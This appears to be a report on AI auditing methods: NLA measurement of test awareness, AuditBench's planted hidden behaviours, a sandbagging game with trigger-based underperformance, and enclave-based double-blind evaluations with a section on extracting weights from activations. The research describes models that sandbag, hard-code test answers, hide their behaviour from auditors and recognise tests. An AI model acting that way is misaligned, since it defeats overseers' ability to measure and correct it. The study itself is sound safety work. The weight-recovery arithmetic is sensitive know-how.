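Anthropic used an NLA on Claude Opus 4.6 to look for awareness of being tested. In a test of whether the model takes destructive actions while coding, such as deleting important files, the NLA indicated awareness 16 percent of the time, though the model's output never mentioned being tested. The figure was 26 percent for problems from SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, and under 1 percent for real conversations on claude.ai.

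The 16 percent is the share of transcripts in which at least one of 50 descriptions, each of a random token, showed awareness. Counting transcripts this way magnifies small errors. If one description in 1,000 were a false alarm, about 5 percent of transcripts would count as aware from false alarms alone. The low figure for real conversations suggests that false alarms are rarer than that, at least on ordinary text.

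The rule can also miss awareness. In Anthropic's blackmail test, the NLA found awareness in fewer transcripts than the number in which the model openly mentioned it, apparently because the 50 sampled tokens are a small part of a reply thousands of tokens long. Even the descriptions of tokens right next to an open mention did not show awareness.

Other experiments support using the measure to compare tests. NLA-measured awareness rose when the researchers steered the model towards believing it was in a test and fell when they steered it away. It also tended to fall when they made prompts more realistic. But the descriptions often contain false details. One described a passage about "wearing my white jacket" that did not exist. Broad themes and claims that recur across several tokens are more reliable than specific details.

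### Anthropic's change of priorities

Anthropic's interpretability team long aimed to explain models fully by breaking them into understandable components and working out how those interact. On 3 December 2026, Lindsey announced in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team had shifted much of its effort to work likely to help AI safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Google DeepMind's interpretability team had described a similar change a year earlier in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025).

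One of Lindsey's reasons also matters for outside auditors. Models are getting better at solving problems without writing out their reasoning, so the text may reveal less about what they are doing. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better at this than earlier Claude models, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Raw reasoning is the most useful thing a text endpoint can offer auditors. If this trend continues, it will become less useful, and auditors will need activations more.

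### AuditBench: better prompts beat activations

The largest comparison of audit tools so far nevertheless favoured text-based tools. Sheshadri and colleagues planted 14 behaviours in copies of Llama 3.3 70B, including flattery, invented citations and a subtle preference for Russia's interests. They planted each behaviour by training on either 6,000 chat transcripts, half of which demonstrated it, or 40,000 documents that described it. They then trained the models not to confess, using either a weaker or a stronger method. Combining the two ways of planting a behaviour with the two ways of preventing confession gave four models per behaviour, or 56 in total.

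The auditor was an agent running Claude Haiku 4.5. It wrote up to about 25,000 tokens while investigating, then made ten guesses, and the audit succeeded if any of them was correct. Sheshadri and colleagues tested 13 sets of tools and ran each set 16 times per model.

| Tools, in addition to ordinary chat | Access to the model | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | text | 35.5% |
| Continuing plain text, with a helper model | text without the chat format | 58.0% |
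| Writing the user's next message, with a helper model | text with control of the format | 53.2% |
| Starting the model's reply, with a helper model | text with control of the reply's opening | 51.6% |
| The same three tools without a helper | as above | 34.5–35.0% |
| Summaries from an automated tester, Petri | text | 30.9% |
| Steering towards honesty | write activations | 22.3% |

The helper model wrote many varied prompts, ran them and returned all the results. Without it, the agent used the same access poorly. For example, it never tried plain-text continuation in two-thirds of the runs that offered it.

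The three winning tools don't need access to activations, but none of them can run through an endpoint that accepts only ordinary chat messages. AuditBench therefore supports asking for a more flexible text endpoint, which is a much smaller request than access to the model's internals.

The advantage also depended heavily on how the behaviour was planted. Plain-text continuation succeeded 87 and 83 percent of the time on the two groups of models trained on documents, which implies an average of about 31 percent on the models trained on transcripts. A model trained on thousands of documents about its own behaviour may well produce similar text when it continues plain text. On the models trained on transcripts and then given the stronger training against confession, no tool beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points. Nobody knows which of these models most resembles one that develops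 a hidden tendency without anyone planting it.

Activation-based tools helped in one group, the document-trained models with the weaker training against confession, where they raised the average success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 percent. On models with the stronger training, they did slightly worse than chat alone. SAEs offered little benefit overall, although they succeeded with the model that was sceptical of regulation. Activation oracles were among the better activation-based tools.

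Part of the shortfall came from the auditor. One model cheated on programming tasks by hard-coding the expected answers. The SAE showed features about the format of programming contests, but the agents then asked generic coding questions and missed the cheating. Haiku 4.5 is also a small model by current standards, and a stronger agent might learn more from the same activations.

### The sandbagging game

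Taylor and colleagues, most of them at UK AISI, tested whether auditors could find models that hide their abilities. A red team prepared five models. Two, Cedar and Oak, underperformed on some tests unless the prompt contained a secret trigger. Cedar had learned to imitate the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B across many tasks. Oak underperformed only on hacking exercises, and its trigger was an unusual indentation in the list of tools. The other three did not hide their abilities, but the red team gave two of them distracting habits, such as using too many double negatives.

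A blue team of three or four people then had 160 person-hours to find the sandbaggers using transcripts, prompts and probes. Afterwards it had another 80 person-hours when it could also fine-tune the models. The team had the weights throughout, but the rules imitated shallower access by limiting how it could use them. The table shows the team's estimate of the probability that each model was sandbagging. An estimate counted as correct if it was at least 90 percent for a sandbagger or at most 50 percent for an honest model.

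| Model | Truth | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | sandbagging | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | sandbagging | 93% | 49% |
| Baobab | honest | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | honest | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | honest | 95% | 95% |

The team got one model right in the first phase and two in the second. Reading transcripts failed because Cedar made the same kinds of mistakes a weak model would. Yew, which was Llama-3.1-8B padded with layers that did nothing, looked suspicious because the team expected more from a model of its apparent size. Different prompts also raised some honest models' scores by more than Cedar's.

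With access to activations, a linear probe trained on honest and dishonest statements correctly pointed to Cedar as deceptive, giving it high deception scores on many tests. But double negatives also triggered the probes, and the team could not confirm that they were detecting deception. The team disregarded the probe evidence and concluded that Cedar was the only model fit for release.

Fine-tuning exposed the capability Cedar had been hiding. For each test, the team trained the model on one correct solution from a stronger model, and Cedar's scores rose roughly in line with how much it had been hiding. Some honest models improved too. Baobab gained 10 percentage points on a science test, and so did an honest reference model on a reasoning test. The team kept whichever training checkpoint gave the largest gain, which would tend to exaggerate the improvement for every model.

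Oak escaped because the team ran out of time to train it on the hacking exercises, and training on other tasks did not affect its performance on those exercises. A later check found that training on one solved exercise would have raised its score by about 35 points. The secret trigger raised it by only 13, so this training probably did more than undo the sandbagging.

Training the models to stop refusing did not recover any hidden performance. An auditor who received only a version trained to refuse less, like the one OpenAI gave government testers for GPT-5.5, would probably have missed both sandbagging models.

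Taylor and colleagues tried SAEs after the game, when they already knew the answers. Cedar and Oak had active features related to errors, hedging and refusal. But in the original, honest Llama model, the strongest feature during the tests was about refusing an unethical request, even though the tests contained no explicit refusals. An auditor could easily have accused that model of sandbagging. The researchers remained divided on whether SAEs would have helped.

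The method that worked best needs a training service and a correct solution, but not access to activations. A real sandbagger might be harder to expose than Cedar and Oak, which had learned to underperform as a reflex. A model that reasoned about when to hold back could do well on any task it recognised as training and still underperform elsewhere. Oak's results show how an audit could miss this, since auditors learned nothing about its performance on one task by training it on another.

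## The 2026 double-blind test of a Gemini model in an enclave

An auditor who uses a developer's API or training service has to send the test material to the company under test. On 27 August 2026, Google DeepMind and four partners announced a pilot that avoided this. Two outside auditors ran secret prompts on Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a proprietary Google model, inside an enclave, without receiving its weights. The auditors were AVERI, the nonprofit behind the AI Assurance Levels, and the Singapore AI Safety Institute. MLCommons, an industry consortium that produces AI benchmarks, supplied AVERI's prompts, and the nonprofit OpenMined supplied PySyft, the software that coordinated the work. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) called it the first such test of a proprietary "frontier class" model.

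### Secrets on both sides

In *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025) explain that developers have more than weights to protect, since a competitor could also exploit a model's architecture, training methods and procedures for generating replies. They also argue that existing arrangements neglect auditors' secrets. If test prompts end up in a model's training data, the model's later scores partly reflect memorization. A developer that knows how an auditor grades replies can train the model to satisfy the grader. Prompts about weapons or cyberattacks may also be dangerous in themselves.

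Prompts can leak without anyone intending to cheat. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026), the joint technical report on the pilot, cites evidence that benchmark questions had leaked into the training of about half of 31 models. Developers often promise not to log an auditor's prompts, but the auditor has to trust them to keep that promise through every later training run. Some benchmark makers hold back their best questions instead. Bucknall and colleagues point out that OpenAI's o3 was tested on the "semi-private" questions of ARC-AGI, a reasoning test, but not on the fully private ones.

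An auditor could also protect the prompts by running the model on their own machines, but Trask and colleagues know of no outside auditor who has received a leading model's weights for that purpose.

### Memory that the machine's operator cannot read

Whoever runs a computer can normally read everything in its memory. They can also run a different program from the one a customer asked for and send back false results. An enclave, or trusted execution environment (TEE), guards against both.

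The manufacturer burns secret numbers into each chip, and the chip derives a private key from them. Each time an enclave starts, the chip also creates a temporary key, which it uses to encrypt everything the enclave holds in memory and destroys when the enclave stops. A cloud company that inspected the memory would find only encrypted data, because the keys stay in hardware that the company's software cannot read.

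Language models run mostly on GPUs, which are separate chips from the processor, so data also needs protection as it moves between the two. Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) describes one way to do this. The processor's enclave decrypts the data and encrypts it again for the GPU, which decrypts it in its own private memory. The GPU also switches off debugging tools and performance counters that might reveal information about the job. NVIDIA's H100, the GPU in the pilot, has this protection built in. The model still does its arithmetic on decrypted numbers, so security depends on trusting the hardware, which some cryptographic schemes don't require.

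### Checking the code before sending the prompts

Encrypted memory is no help if the program inside the enclave sends the prompts to the developer. The auditor needs to know which program is running, and attestation provides the evidence. It relies on a hash function H, which turns a file of any size into a short fingerprint. If anyone changes the file, the fingerprint changes too. As the enclave starts, each layer of software takes a fingerprint of the next layer before handing over control. In simplified form:

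r₁ = H(firmware)

r₂ = H(r₁, operating system)

r₃ = H(r₂, application)

A change to any layer changes r₃. The chip signs the fingerprints with its private key, and the manufacturer publishes a certificate confirming that the key belongs to a genuine chip.

Before sending any prompts, the auditor checks the signature and compares the fingerprints with the expected values. The auditor also sends the enclave a random number to include in its signed report, so nobody can pass off an old report as a new one. The report contains a public key that the enclave created when it started. The auditor uses this key to set up an encrypted connection that ends inside that enclave.

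A fingerprint shows only that the enclave is running some fixed program. To identify the program, someone has to build the published source code and get the same fingerprint. This requires a reproducible build, in which the same source code always produces the same file. The auditor can leave this work to anyone they trust, and a single honest person who gets a different fingerprint can expose a substitution. The source code for the lowest layers of the chip's software is secret, so nobody outside the manufacturer can rebuild them, and the auditor has to trust Intel or AMD for those layers.

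### Hidden code built from approved functions

These protections defend one customer against a cloud company, but a double-blind test has to protect two customers from each other. Trask and colleagues start from a classic puzzle: two millionaires want to know who is richer without revealing their wealth. With an enclave, the millionaires can agree on a short public program that compares two numbers, outputs who is richer and deletes everything. Both check the attestation and then send in their numbers.

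Audits are harder because the programs themselves contain secrets. The developer's inference code, which runs the model, reveals how the model is built. The auditor's grading code reveals what the test rewards. Yet each side wants to inspect the other's code before trusting it. Bucknall and colleagues express this kind of conflict with sets. Let P be the information a party keeps private and R the information it requires from the other party, with D for the developer and A for the auditor. A mutual privacy problem exists when

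P_D ∩ R_A ≠ ∅ and P_A ∩ R_D ≠ ∅

Each side needs something the other wants to hide, such as the inference code in one case and the grading code in the other.

In the proposed solution, the developer writes its inference code with a public library such as PyTorch. The code is then a long series of public functions that add, multiply and rearrange tables of numbers, and only the arrangement of those functions is secret. The developer can black out parts of the code, and a program called syft-restrict checks that the hidden parts use only functions on an approved list. If none of those functions can send data over a network, or write it where something else would send it, the hidden code cannot send data out, so the auditor can approve it without learning how the model works. The auditor can hide grading code from the developer in the same way.

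The list controls what hidden code can call, but not what it puts into the result. Grading code that uses only simple arithmetic could still copy some of the weights into a column of supposed scores. Trask and colleagues say that the auditor's list should exclude functions that leak intellectual property, but they don't explain how to identify them. A tight limit on how much data can leave the enclave would help, because real scores take up far less space than weights.

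### The seven steps

The procedure that Trask and colleagues propose has seven steps.

1. The developer gathers the weights and inference code, and the auditor gathers the prompts and test code. They confirm that they want to work together.
2. One party starts the enclave, usually with a cloud company, and pays for it. That party can switch the enclave off but gets no other privileges.
3. Each party uses PySyft to request a signed attestation from the enclave.
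4. If the two sides' code has to fit together closely, each can upload a mock model or mock prompts for the other to work with. They can skip this when the model has a standard interface.
5. Each party uploads its real assets and its code, with any secret parts blacked out.
6. Each party reviews the other's visible code, along with syft-restrict's report on the hidden parts, and decides whether to approve it.
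7. Once both have approved, the enclave runs the code and releases the result to one or both parties, as they chose when they submitted the code.

### One GPU and a set of unused prompts

The pilot ran on a Google Cloud machine with an Intel processor's enclave and a single H100. Google sent the uncompressed weights into the enclave and ran the model there with its own software. AVERI's prompts came from the reserve set of AILuminate, MLCommons' safety benchmark, and no model had ever processed them. They covered subjects such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, hate speech and self-harm. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* reports that the Singapore institute ran its test after AVERI's. The institute used its own private prompts to try to draw out content that would be harmful in Singapore.

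In the general design, the enclave calculates overall scores and releases only those. AVERI instead decrypted the model's replies, and its staff graded them.

| Item in AVERI's test | Who supplied it | Who was meant to be able to read it |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Google | Google |
| Inference code | Google | Google, and AVERI in part |
| Prompts | MLCommons; AVERI encrypted them | AVERI |
| Replies | the model, inside the enclave | AVERI |
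| Grades | AVERI's staff | AVERI, which gave Google a confidential report |

Carly Tryens wrote AVERI's report on the pilot. According to MINT Research's summary of it, *AVERI tested Gemini on prompts Google was never allowed to see*, AVERI gave Google qualitative findings and some small-scale figures. Nobody published a safety score, so the public learned only about the method. AVERI took no payment for the work. It refuses cash from leading AI companies but accepts API credits from several of them, including Google DeepMind.

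The choice of model also limits how far the pilot's results apply to current systems. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite was already more than a year old, as Google had made it generally available in July 2025 as the fastest and cheapest model in its family. An H100 with 80 gigabytes of memory can hold at most 80 billion parameters at one byte each, so a model with a trillion parameters would need at least 13 such GPUs, with protected connections between them. Trask and colleagues name clusters of this kind as their next goal.

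### Private sampling, with no view inside the model

In AVERI's test, the auditor could send prompts and read the replies, as with an ordinary text API. An enclave can also run code that reads or changes a model's internals, but the pilot gave neither auditor a way to do this. It therefore did not support audit methods that need such access, and the statistical limits of sampling applied in full. Hiding the prompts from Google also did nothing to stop the model from recognising a test.

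The auditors did gain confidentiality for their prompts. A prompt sent through an API may end up in the next model's training data, which would make the prompt less useful for later tests. If the enclave works as intended, AVERI can use the same prompts on Google's next model and compare the results fairly. Government auditors have more to gain, because some of their prompts contain information that they could not send to a company.

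The auditors also got evidence of which code ran. UK AISI lacked such evidence when it could not confirm that OpenAI had given it the final GPT-5.5 safeguards. But Trask and colleagues describe no check that the weights in the enclave matched those serving Google's customers. Without one, a developer could run an honest, fully attested test of one version of a model and sell another.

The approval process may slow auditors who want to follow up a surprising reply. Approved code could accept a new batch of prompts without another review, but both sides would have to approve a new testing method.

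### Google's place in the chain of trust

The usual argument for enclaves is that the cloud company and the chip's manufacturer would have to collude to break them. In the pilot, Google was both the cloud company and the developer, so AVERI was hiding its prompts from the operator of the machine that processed them.

Trask and colleagues acknowledge several gaps between the pilot and their design. Running Gemini with only open-source components would have taken too much engineering, so Google kept some proprietary functions, and the auditors could not inspect all the code or check all of it against an approved list. This affects the central claim, because that check would have shown that Google's hidden code could not copy the prompts. AVERI knew about the problem and accepted the setup.

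The operating system had a related weakness. Google publishes the system's source code and expected fingerprints, and outsiders have validated the build process. But each build uses private signing keys, so nobody else can reproduce it exactly. Google's services also sign and verify the attestation report. An auditor who suspected Google of deliberate fraud would therefore have to trust Google for part of the verification.

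The setup makes an accidental leak of the evaluator's prompts to Google much less likely than an API does, since the prompts never pass through Google's ordinary servers and logs. It would also make a deliberate leak harder to carry out and excuse, but it does not rule one out. The evidence therefore supports a weaker claim than Isaac and colleagues' statement that Google "cannot see the evaluator's test prompts".

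Physical attacks are a further problem because they could give the party hosting the enclave more than the ability to shut it off. *TEE Anchor* (2026), a paper on defences against such attacks, describes practical ones from 2025 that extract secrets from enclaves but require someone to attach a device to the machine. Guarded data centres are safer, as the paper points out, but the guards work for the operator and offer an auditor little protection if the operator is the developer. If the auditor held the machine instead, the developer would have to worry that the auditor could extract its weights.

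Software mistakes can be just as serious. *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026), by the security company Trail of Bits, describes 28 problems in an enclave system, eight of them severe. One was that the system loaded some configuration files after taking its fingerprint. A malicious insider at Meta, WhatsApp's owner, could have used those files to load other code, and the attestation would still have looked normal.

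An attestation covers only what the system measures, and Trask and colleagues' system takes fingerprints as software loads. They speculate that an enclave would halt if a model tampered with its own test software, because the fingerprint would no longer match, but catching tampering after loading would require further measurements.

*How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference* (Miller, 2026) describes a campaign that planted fake secrets in prompts to AI providers and watched for anyone who used them. After the campaign revealed a breach or misuse, OpenRouter, a service that passes prompts on to many providers, disconnected three of them, apparently including one that runs models only in enclaves.

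### The 2024 rehearsal with GPT-2

Anthropic and UK AISI had tried a similar procedure in 2024, without real secrets. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, describes the trial. It used GPT-2, a small public model, in place of Anthropic's models, and five rows of CAMEL-bio, a public biology dataset, in place of a confidential test. The trial ran on an H100 in Microsoft's cloud, and both sides could see the model's full architecture.

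Agreeing on the computation and running it took 28 minutes and 3 seconds, even with everyone on the same call. The enclave took 1 minute and 11 seconds, about 4 percent of that time, to receive the data, run the model and return the results. People spent the rest reviewing and approving. A realistic audit would involve far more code, and lawyers would also have to negotiate agreements. The 2026 team likewise found that legal agreements and code review were the main obstacles.

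Computing costs get less attention because they are expected to be low. Both teams put the overhead of a GPU enclave below 5 percent, which would add less than 15 cents an hour to a GPU that costs $3 an hour. But the 2026 report took this figure from a 2023 article about the H100 by NVIDIA, which makes the chip, and gives no timings from the Gemini pilot. The figure is plausible for one GPU but doesn't cover large clusters.

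The 2024 trial was more independent than the 2026 test in one respect. Microsoft ran the cloud, and Microsoft and NVIDIA verified the attestation, so neither Anthropic nor UK AISI controlled the hardware or the verification. A developer as large as Google can use its own cloud, but an auditor has good reason to ask for another company's. More trials may follow, since NIST, the US standards agency, has announced an agreement under which CAISI and OpenMined will study confidential tests using PySyft.

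### Attestable Audits and the cost of doing without a GPU

*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) presents a prototype that also addresses the problem of a developer testing one model and selling another. The enclave takes fingerprints of the model, the test code and the test data, signs a statement linking them to the result, and publishes the statement in a public log. When a customer uses the model, a second enclave checks that the fingerprint of the loaded weights matches the one in the log. It then signs each reply, so the customer has evidence that the reply came from the audited model.

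This could help with cases like the GPT-5.5 safeguards, but only if the filters that are separate from the weights also ran inside the enclave and the fingerprints covered them. The developer would also have to serve its customers from enclaves, which is a much larger commitment than setting one up for an audit.

The prototype used Amazon's enclaves, which run on CPUs only. To fit Llama-3.1-8B into memory, the researchers compressed its weights to four bits each. They ran 500 prompts from each of three public benchmarks and compared the enclave with other setups. The accuracy figures below come from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge.

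| Setup | Tokens per second | Price per 100,000 tokens | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enclave, 4 processor cores | 1.84 | $5.80 | 51.4% |
| No enclave, 4 cores | 2.04 | $2.61 | 52.6% |
| No enclave, 8 cores | 3.54 | $3.01 | 48.6% |
| GPU, uncompressed model | 202 | $0.12 | 58.9% |

Running the model in the enclave was 110 times slower than on a GPU and cost 48 times as much per token, mostly because the enclave had no GPU. The enclave itself slowed the model by only 10 percent, but it roughly doubled the price because the researchers had to rent a larger machine to get four usable cores. Schnabl and colleagues put the cost at 21.7 times that of a GPU, but according to their table, that ratio applies to processors without an enclave.

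At these speeds, the prototype is practical only for small tests. Looking for a one-in-100,000 behaviour requires 300,000 replies of 500 tokens, which would take one such enclave about two and a half years and cost $8,700. The GPU would finish in nine days for $180. Schnabl and colleagues expected that a version on GPUs with enclave support could reduce the overhead to about five times, still far above NVIDIA's 5 percent. Neither figure comes from timing an audit on that hardware.

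Their design still requires trust in the hardware's maker, in this case Amazon. They suggest running the same audit on several makers' enclaves, so that people can choose which attestation to believe. This would make a false result harder to pass off as genuine, but it would put the weights and prompts at greater risk, because a flaw in any one enclave could expose them.

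## Reading and steering a model inside an enclave

The auditors in the Gemini pilot received only text, but an enclave can also run software that reads and changes a model's activations. Pour Demain, an AI policy think tank in Brussels, has designed a system for this and tried part of it on a platform from Tinfoil, a company that sells enclave hosting. The system is meant to find problems that prompts can miss, such as suppressed abilities and hazardous knowledge that a developer has not fully removed. Pour Demain presented the design at ICML 2026, a machine learning conference, as *Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations*. Alejandro Tlaie Boria did the research, which followed a 2025 paper with Jimmy Farrell, *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations*.

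### The menu and the exit

The design combines confidential hardware, an interface with a fixed menu of measurements, and controlled release of results. The hardware protects the weights and the auditor's tests as it did in the Gemini pilot. The menu consists of activation capture, steering, input gradients and expert-routing analysis.

Many large models contain groups of smaller networks called experts, and in each layer a router picks a few experts for each token. An auditor could record these choices and check, for example, whether the model uses different experts when a prompt looks like a test. The records are small. If each of 60 layers picks 8 of 256 experts, the choices take 480 bytes per token, compared with 14.3 kilobytes for the activations of one layer that is 7,168 numbers wide.

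With a fixed menu, the auditor can request a measurement by sending settings and numbers, so nobody has to review a new program for each request. An auditor who sees a surprising reply could capture activations, build a steering vector from them and test it in the same session. In the Gemini pilot, a new testing method would have needed approval from both sides.

Software restricts and monitors the data that the auditor takes out of the enclave. Pour Demain considered the hardware ready for production but said the measurement interface still had to be built and validated.

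The design also offers three deployment arrangements that distribute trust differently, in the hope that more developers will take part. Whoever hosts an enclave could attack it physically, so if either the developer or the auditor hosts it, the other is exposed. A cloud company or public body could host it instead, if neither side fears that the host will collude with the other.

### The test on GLM-5.1

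*Auditing a frontier model without seeing its weights* (McCann-Sayles and Verma, 2026) is Tinfoil's account of the test. Pour Demain ran vLLM-Lens, UK AISI's tool for reading and steering activations, on GLM-5.1, which has about 744 billion parameters and ran on eight H200 GPUs. The enclave slowed the model by 33 to 38 percent with vLLM-Lens attached, compared with about 5 to 7 percent for ordinary serving.

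| Setup | Without enclave | With enclave | Extra time | Extra time for GLM-5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary serving | 0.445 s | 0.494 s | 11.1% | 6.7% |
| One instruction at a time | 1.589 s | 2.114 s | 33.1% | – |
| One instruction at a time, with vLLM-Lens | 1.567 s | 2.168 s | 38.3% | 33.4% |

The times appear to come from a second model, which McCann-Sayles and Verma do not name. GLM-5.1 was therefore at the bottom of the 33 to 38 percent range. The second model's overhead in ordinary serving was 11.1 percent, well above the usual range.

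Most of the slowdown comes from the link between the processor and the GPU. Generating one token takes hundreds of GPU operations, and the processor has to start each of them. To save time, vLLM normally records these operations once and replays them with a single instruction per token. vLLM-Lens copies activations with small pieces of Python code that run between operations, and a replay would skip them. It therefore turns the recording off, so the processor has to start each operation separately again.

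In an enclave, each of those instructions crosses an encrypted link, while the GPU's own calculations run at nearly full speed. The encryption added 0.05 seconds when vLLM used the recording and 0.53 seconds when it did not. NVIDIA, which makes the GPUs, gives a similar explanation for its newer Blackwell chips, where the delay from submitting work securely affects small units of work most. The middle row of the table separates this effect from the overhead of vLLM-Lens itself, which added only about five percentage points.

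The 33 to 38 percent figure comes from comparing slow operation inside an enclave with slow operation outside one. Reading activations inside an enclave took 4.9 times as long as ordinary serving outside one (2.168 seconds against 0.445), but most of that increase would occur without an enclave too. UK AISI had measured a much smaller slowdown of about 20 percent for vLLM-Lens, probably because it generated 1,000 replies and could process many of them together. McCann-Sayles and Verma suggest turning off the recording only for the layers under study, but nobody tried this in the test.

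Even the unimproved version is cheap for an audit. The lie-detection run on Kimi K2.5 described earlier used 1.2 GPU-hours outside an enclave. With 38 percent overhead, the same run inside one would use about 1.7 GPU-hours and cost about $5 at $3 per GPU-hour.

### What the test left open

The timings cover about half of the menu. vLLM-Lens can capture activations and steer the model, but it does not report expert routing or compute input gradients. Gradients need a backward pass through the model, and vLLM is built only for forward passes. Pour Demain also demonstrated its access controls, but this is much weaker evidence that they work than a test in which skilled attackers try to get data past them.

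The test also put no secrets at risk, because GLM-5.1's weights have been public under the MIT licence since April 2026, as SemiAnalysis notes. The result shows that the software runs on a very large model with a tolerable slowdown, but it gives no evidence that a developer would let an outsider use the software on a secret model. Tinfoil also has a commercial interest in a favourable result, though the slowdown it reports is unflattering.

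The hardware would limit some developers. At one byte per parameter, GLM-5.1 takes up 744 gigabytes, which fits in the 1,128 gigabytes of memory on eight H200s. A model with two trillion parameters would need at least 15 such GPUs, more than a standard machine holds, and Trask and colleagues expect audits of the largest models to need protected clusters. Tinfoil (2026) reports that NVIDIA's Vera Rubin generation allows enclaves that span several machines. *Confidential Computing for AI Workloads*, by elsiejang1, reports that Google's own AI chips, called TPUs, did not yet support confidential computing in late 2025, so an auditor could not use this kind of enclave to test a model on the TPUs that serve it to customers.

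*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes a gap between the secure audit infrastructure that is possible and what anyone has implemented. *A Blueprint for a Secure EU AI Audit Ecosystem* proposes closing it with voluntary pilots, followed by mandatory audits once the pilots have shown that they are feasible. Tlaie Boria, who had by then moved to OpenMined, was due to present a proposal for a European pilot to EU officials and others in Brussels in November 2026. OpenMined's announcement of the event, *Enabling Better AI Audits with Privacy‑Enhancing Technologies* (2026), gives an overhead of 5 to 7 percent for ordinary serving of a 744-billion-parameter model. An official planning a pilot that reads activations should plan for the higher overhead of that method.

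### How activations give away a matrix

The exit is the hardest part of the design, because the auditor needs data about the model's internals, and enough of that data can reveal the weights. The simplest case is a linear layer, which multiplies its input x by a matrix W to produce its output y:

y = Wx

Suppose W is a secret 2 × 2 matrix. The input (1, 0) gives the output (2, 3), which must be the first column of W. The input (1, 1) gives (3, 7). Subtracting the first output from the second leaves (1, 4), the second column of W, so two input-output pairs are enough to recover all four weights.

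In general, a layer of width d takes d pairs whose inputs are linearly independent, meaning that none is a weighted sum of the others. An attacker writes the inputs as the columns of a matrix X and the outputs as the columns of Y. Then Y = WX, so

W = YX⁻¹

For d = 7,168, the attacker needs 7,168 tokens, or about 15 replies of 500 tokens. Each token yields 7,168 inputs and 7,168 outputs, which take 28.7 kilobytes at two bytes per number. The total is 206 megabytes, and an ordinary computer can use this data to calculate a matrix of 51 million weights.

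An honest auditor who trains a probe on 10,000 examples exports 143 megabytes from the enclave, so the volume of data alone barely distinguishes a routine audit from the theft of a matrix. It matters more whether the auditor can read both the inputs and the outputs of the same matrix.

The attack is harder on real models. Activations may vary very little in some directions, so small errors in the data become large errors in W. A layer also contains several matrices, with attention and other nonlinear steps between them. If the auditor can read the activations at every such step, that obstacle mostly disappears. *Feasibility of Homomorphic Inference for a Genomic Foundation Model* (2026) examines a system that allows this and concludes that the client could recover the model piece by piece, using regression that takes little compute. The paper does not claim that the system keeps the weights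 secret from a determined client.

A tool that returns only the residual stream reveals much less, because a whole layer separates one reading from the next. An attacker would have to train an imitation of each layer. As a rough estimate, a model with 744 billion parameters in 60 layers has about 12.4 billion per layer. Each token provides 7,168 equations about each layer, so determining all the weights would take at least 1.7 million tokens. The activations before and after every layer for those tokens would total about 1.5 terabytes, twice the size of the model if stored at one byte per parameter.

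The two ends of the model are exceptions. Before the first layer, the residual stream can be just the token's row in the embedding matrix, which is part of the weights. If the vocabulary has 100,000 tokens, an attacker could copy the whole matrix by sending each token once and saving 1.4 gigabytes of activations. At the other end, an attacker who had both the final activations and the logits could solve exactly for the last layer. Carlini and colleagues recovered it only in part from logits alone. A developer that offers both log-probabilities and activations should therefore withhold the activations nearest the output.

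### What egress rules do to the audit

The table shows how different rules would affect the recovery of a single 7,168-wide matrix and three audit methods.

| Egress rule | Recovering the matrix | Probing | Steering | Gradient-guided prompt search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7,168 tokens | possible | possible | possible |
| Activations from one middle layer only | no matching inputs and outputs | depends on the layer | depends on the layer | unaffected |
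| Activations and gradients rounded to 4 bits | takes more tokens | slightly less accurate | slightly less accurate | slightly less efficient |
| Summaries only | 10,000 scores give 0.02% of the equations | the probe must run inside | the server must build the vector | the server must rank the replacement tokens |
| 100 MB in total | just under one matrix | about 7,000 examples at one layer | unaffected | about 350 gradients for a 20-token prompt |

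Limiting which layers an auditor can read blocks the simplest attack and does little to hinder an auditor who already knows which layer to read. But an auditor who doesn't know may miss the problem, as happened in the hidden-goal game when NLAs read too late a layer. Letting the auditor choose one layer after a small trial on several would be better than fixing the layer in advance.

Rounding reduces an attacker's accuracy more than a probe's. A probe adds up thousands of activations, so many of the rounding errors cancel out. An attacker has to recover each weight separately, but can still average away much of the error with more data. Cutting a random error to a tenth takes about 100 times as many tokens, which in this example means about 5 gigabytes of 4-bit numbers. Rounding therefore works best alongside a cap on data.

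Releasing averages instead of raw activations protects a model less than it might seem. Because the layer is linear, the average output equals W times the average input. In the 2 × 2 example, the average input is (1, 0.5) and the average output is (2.5, 5), and W maps the first exactly to the second. An input-output pair averaged over 100 tokens is therefore as useful to an attacker as a pair from a single token. Averaging helps only by reducing how many numbers are released, so a developer should count averages just as it counts raw activations.

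A cap on total output gives the strongest guarantee because it holds regardless of which program produced the data. If only 100 megabytes can leave the enclave, at most 100 megabytes of exact weights can leave. The developer has to apply the cap across all audits combined, since ten auditors with 100 megabytes each could pool their outputs. A cap also cannot prevent someone from training a new model to imitate the old one using its outputs, although a text API already carries that risk.

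An auditor with write access, who can set the input to a weight matrix W and read its output, can extract W one column at a time by choosing inputs with a single 1 and zeros elsewhere. Steering is much safer if the enclave releases only text, but then the auditor can't confirm from the activations that steering suppressed the model's awareness of being tested. The enclave could run that check internally and release a single score, which would reveal very little data.

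### Methods that need the auditor's own code

The menu covers probing, steering and studies of expert routing. Input gradients also allow the standard gradient-guided prompt searches. The auditor could download the gradients or have the server return a ranked list of the most promising replacement tokens. For 20 positions, a list of 100 candidates per position takes 8 kilobytes, while the full gradient takes 287 kilobytes.

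The enclave's fixed interface does not support SAE training, which involves so much data that the training code has to run beside the model. It also does not support the weight updates that fine-tuning needs. An auditor could build some custom attacks by combining the supported operations in new ways, but others need gradients of the auditor's own loss function, which the interface may not compute.

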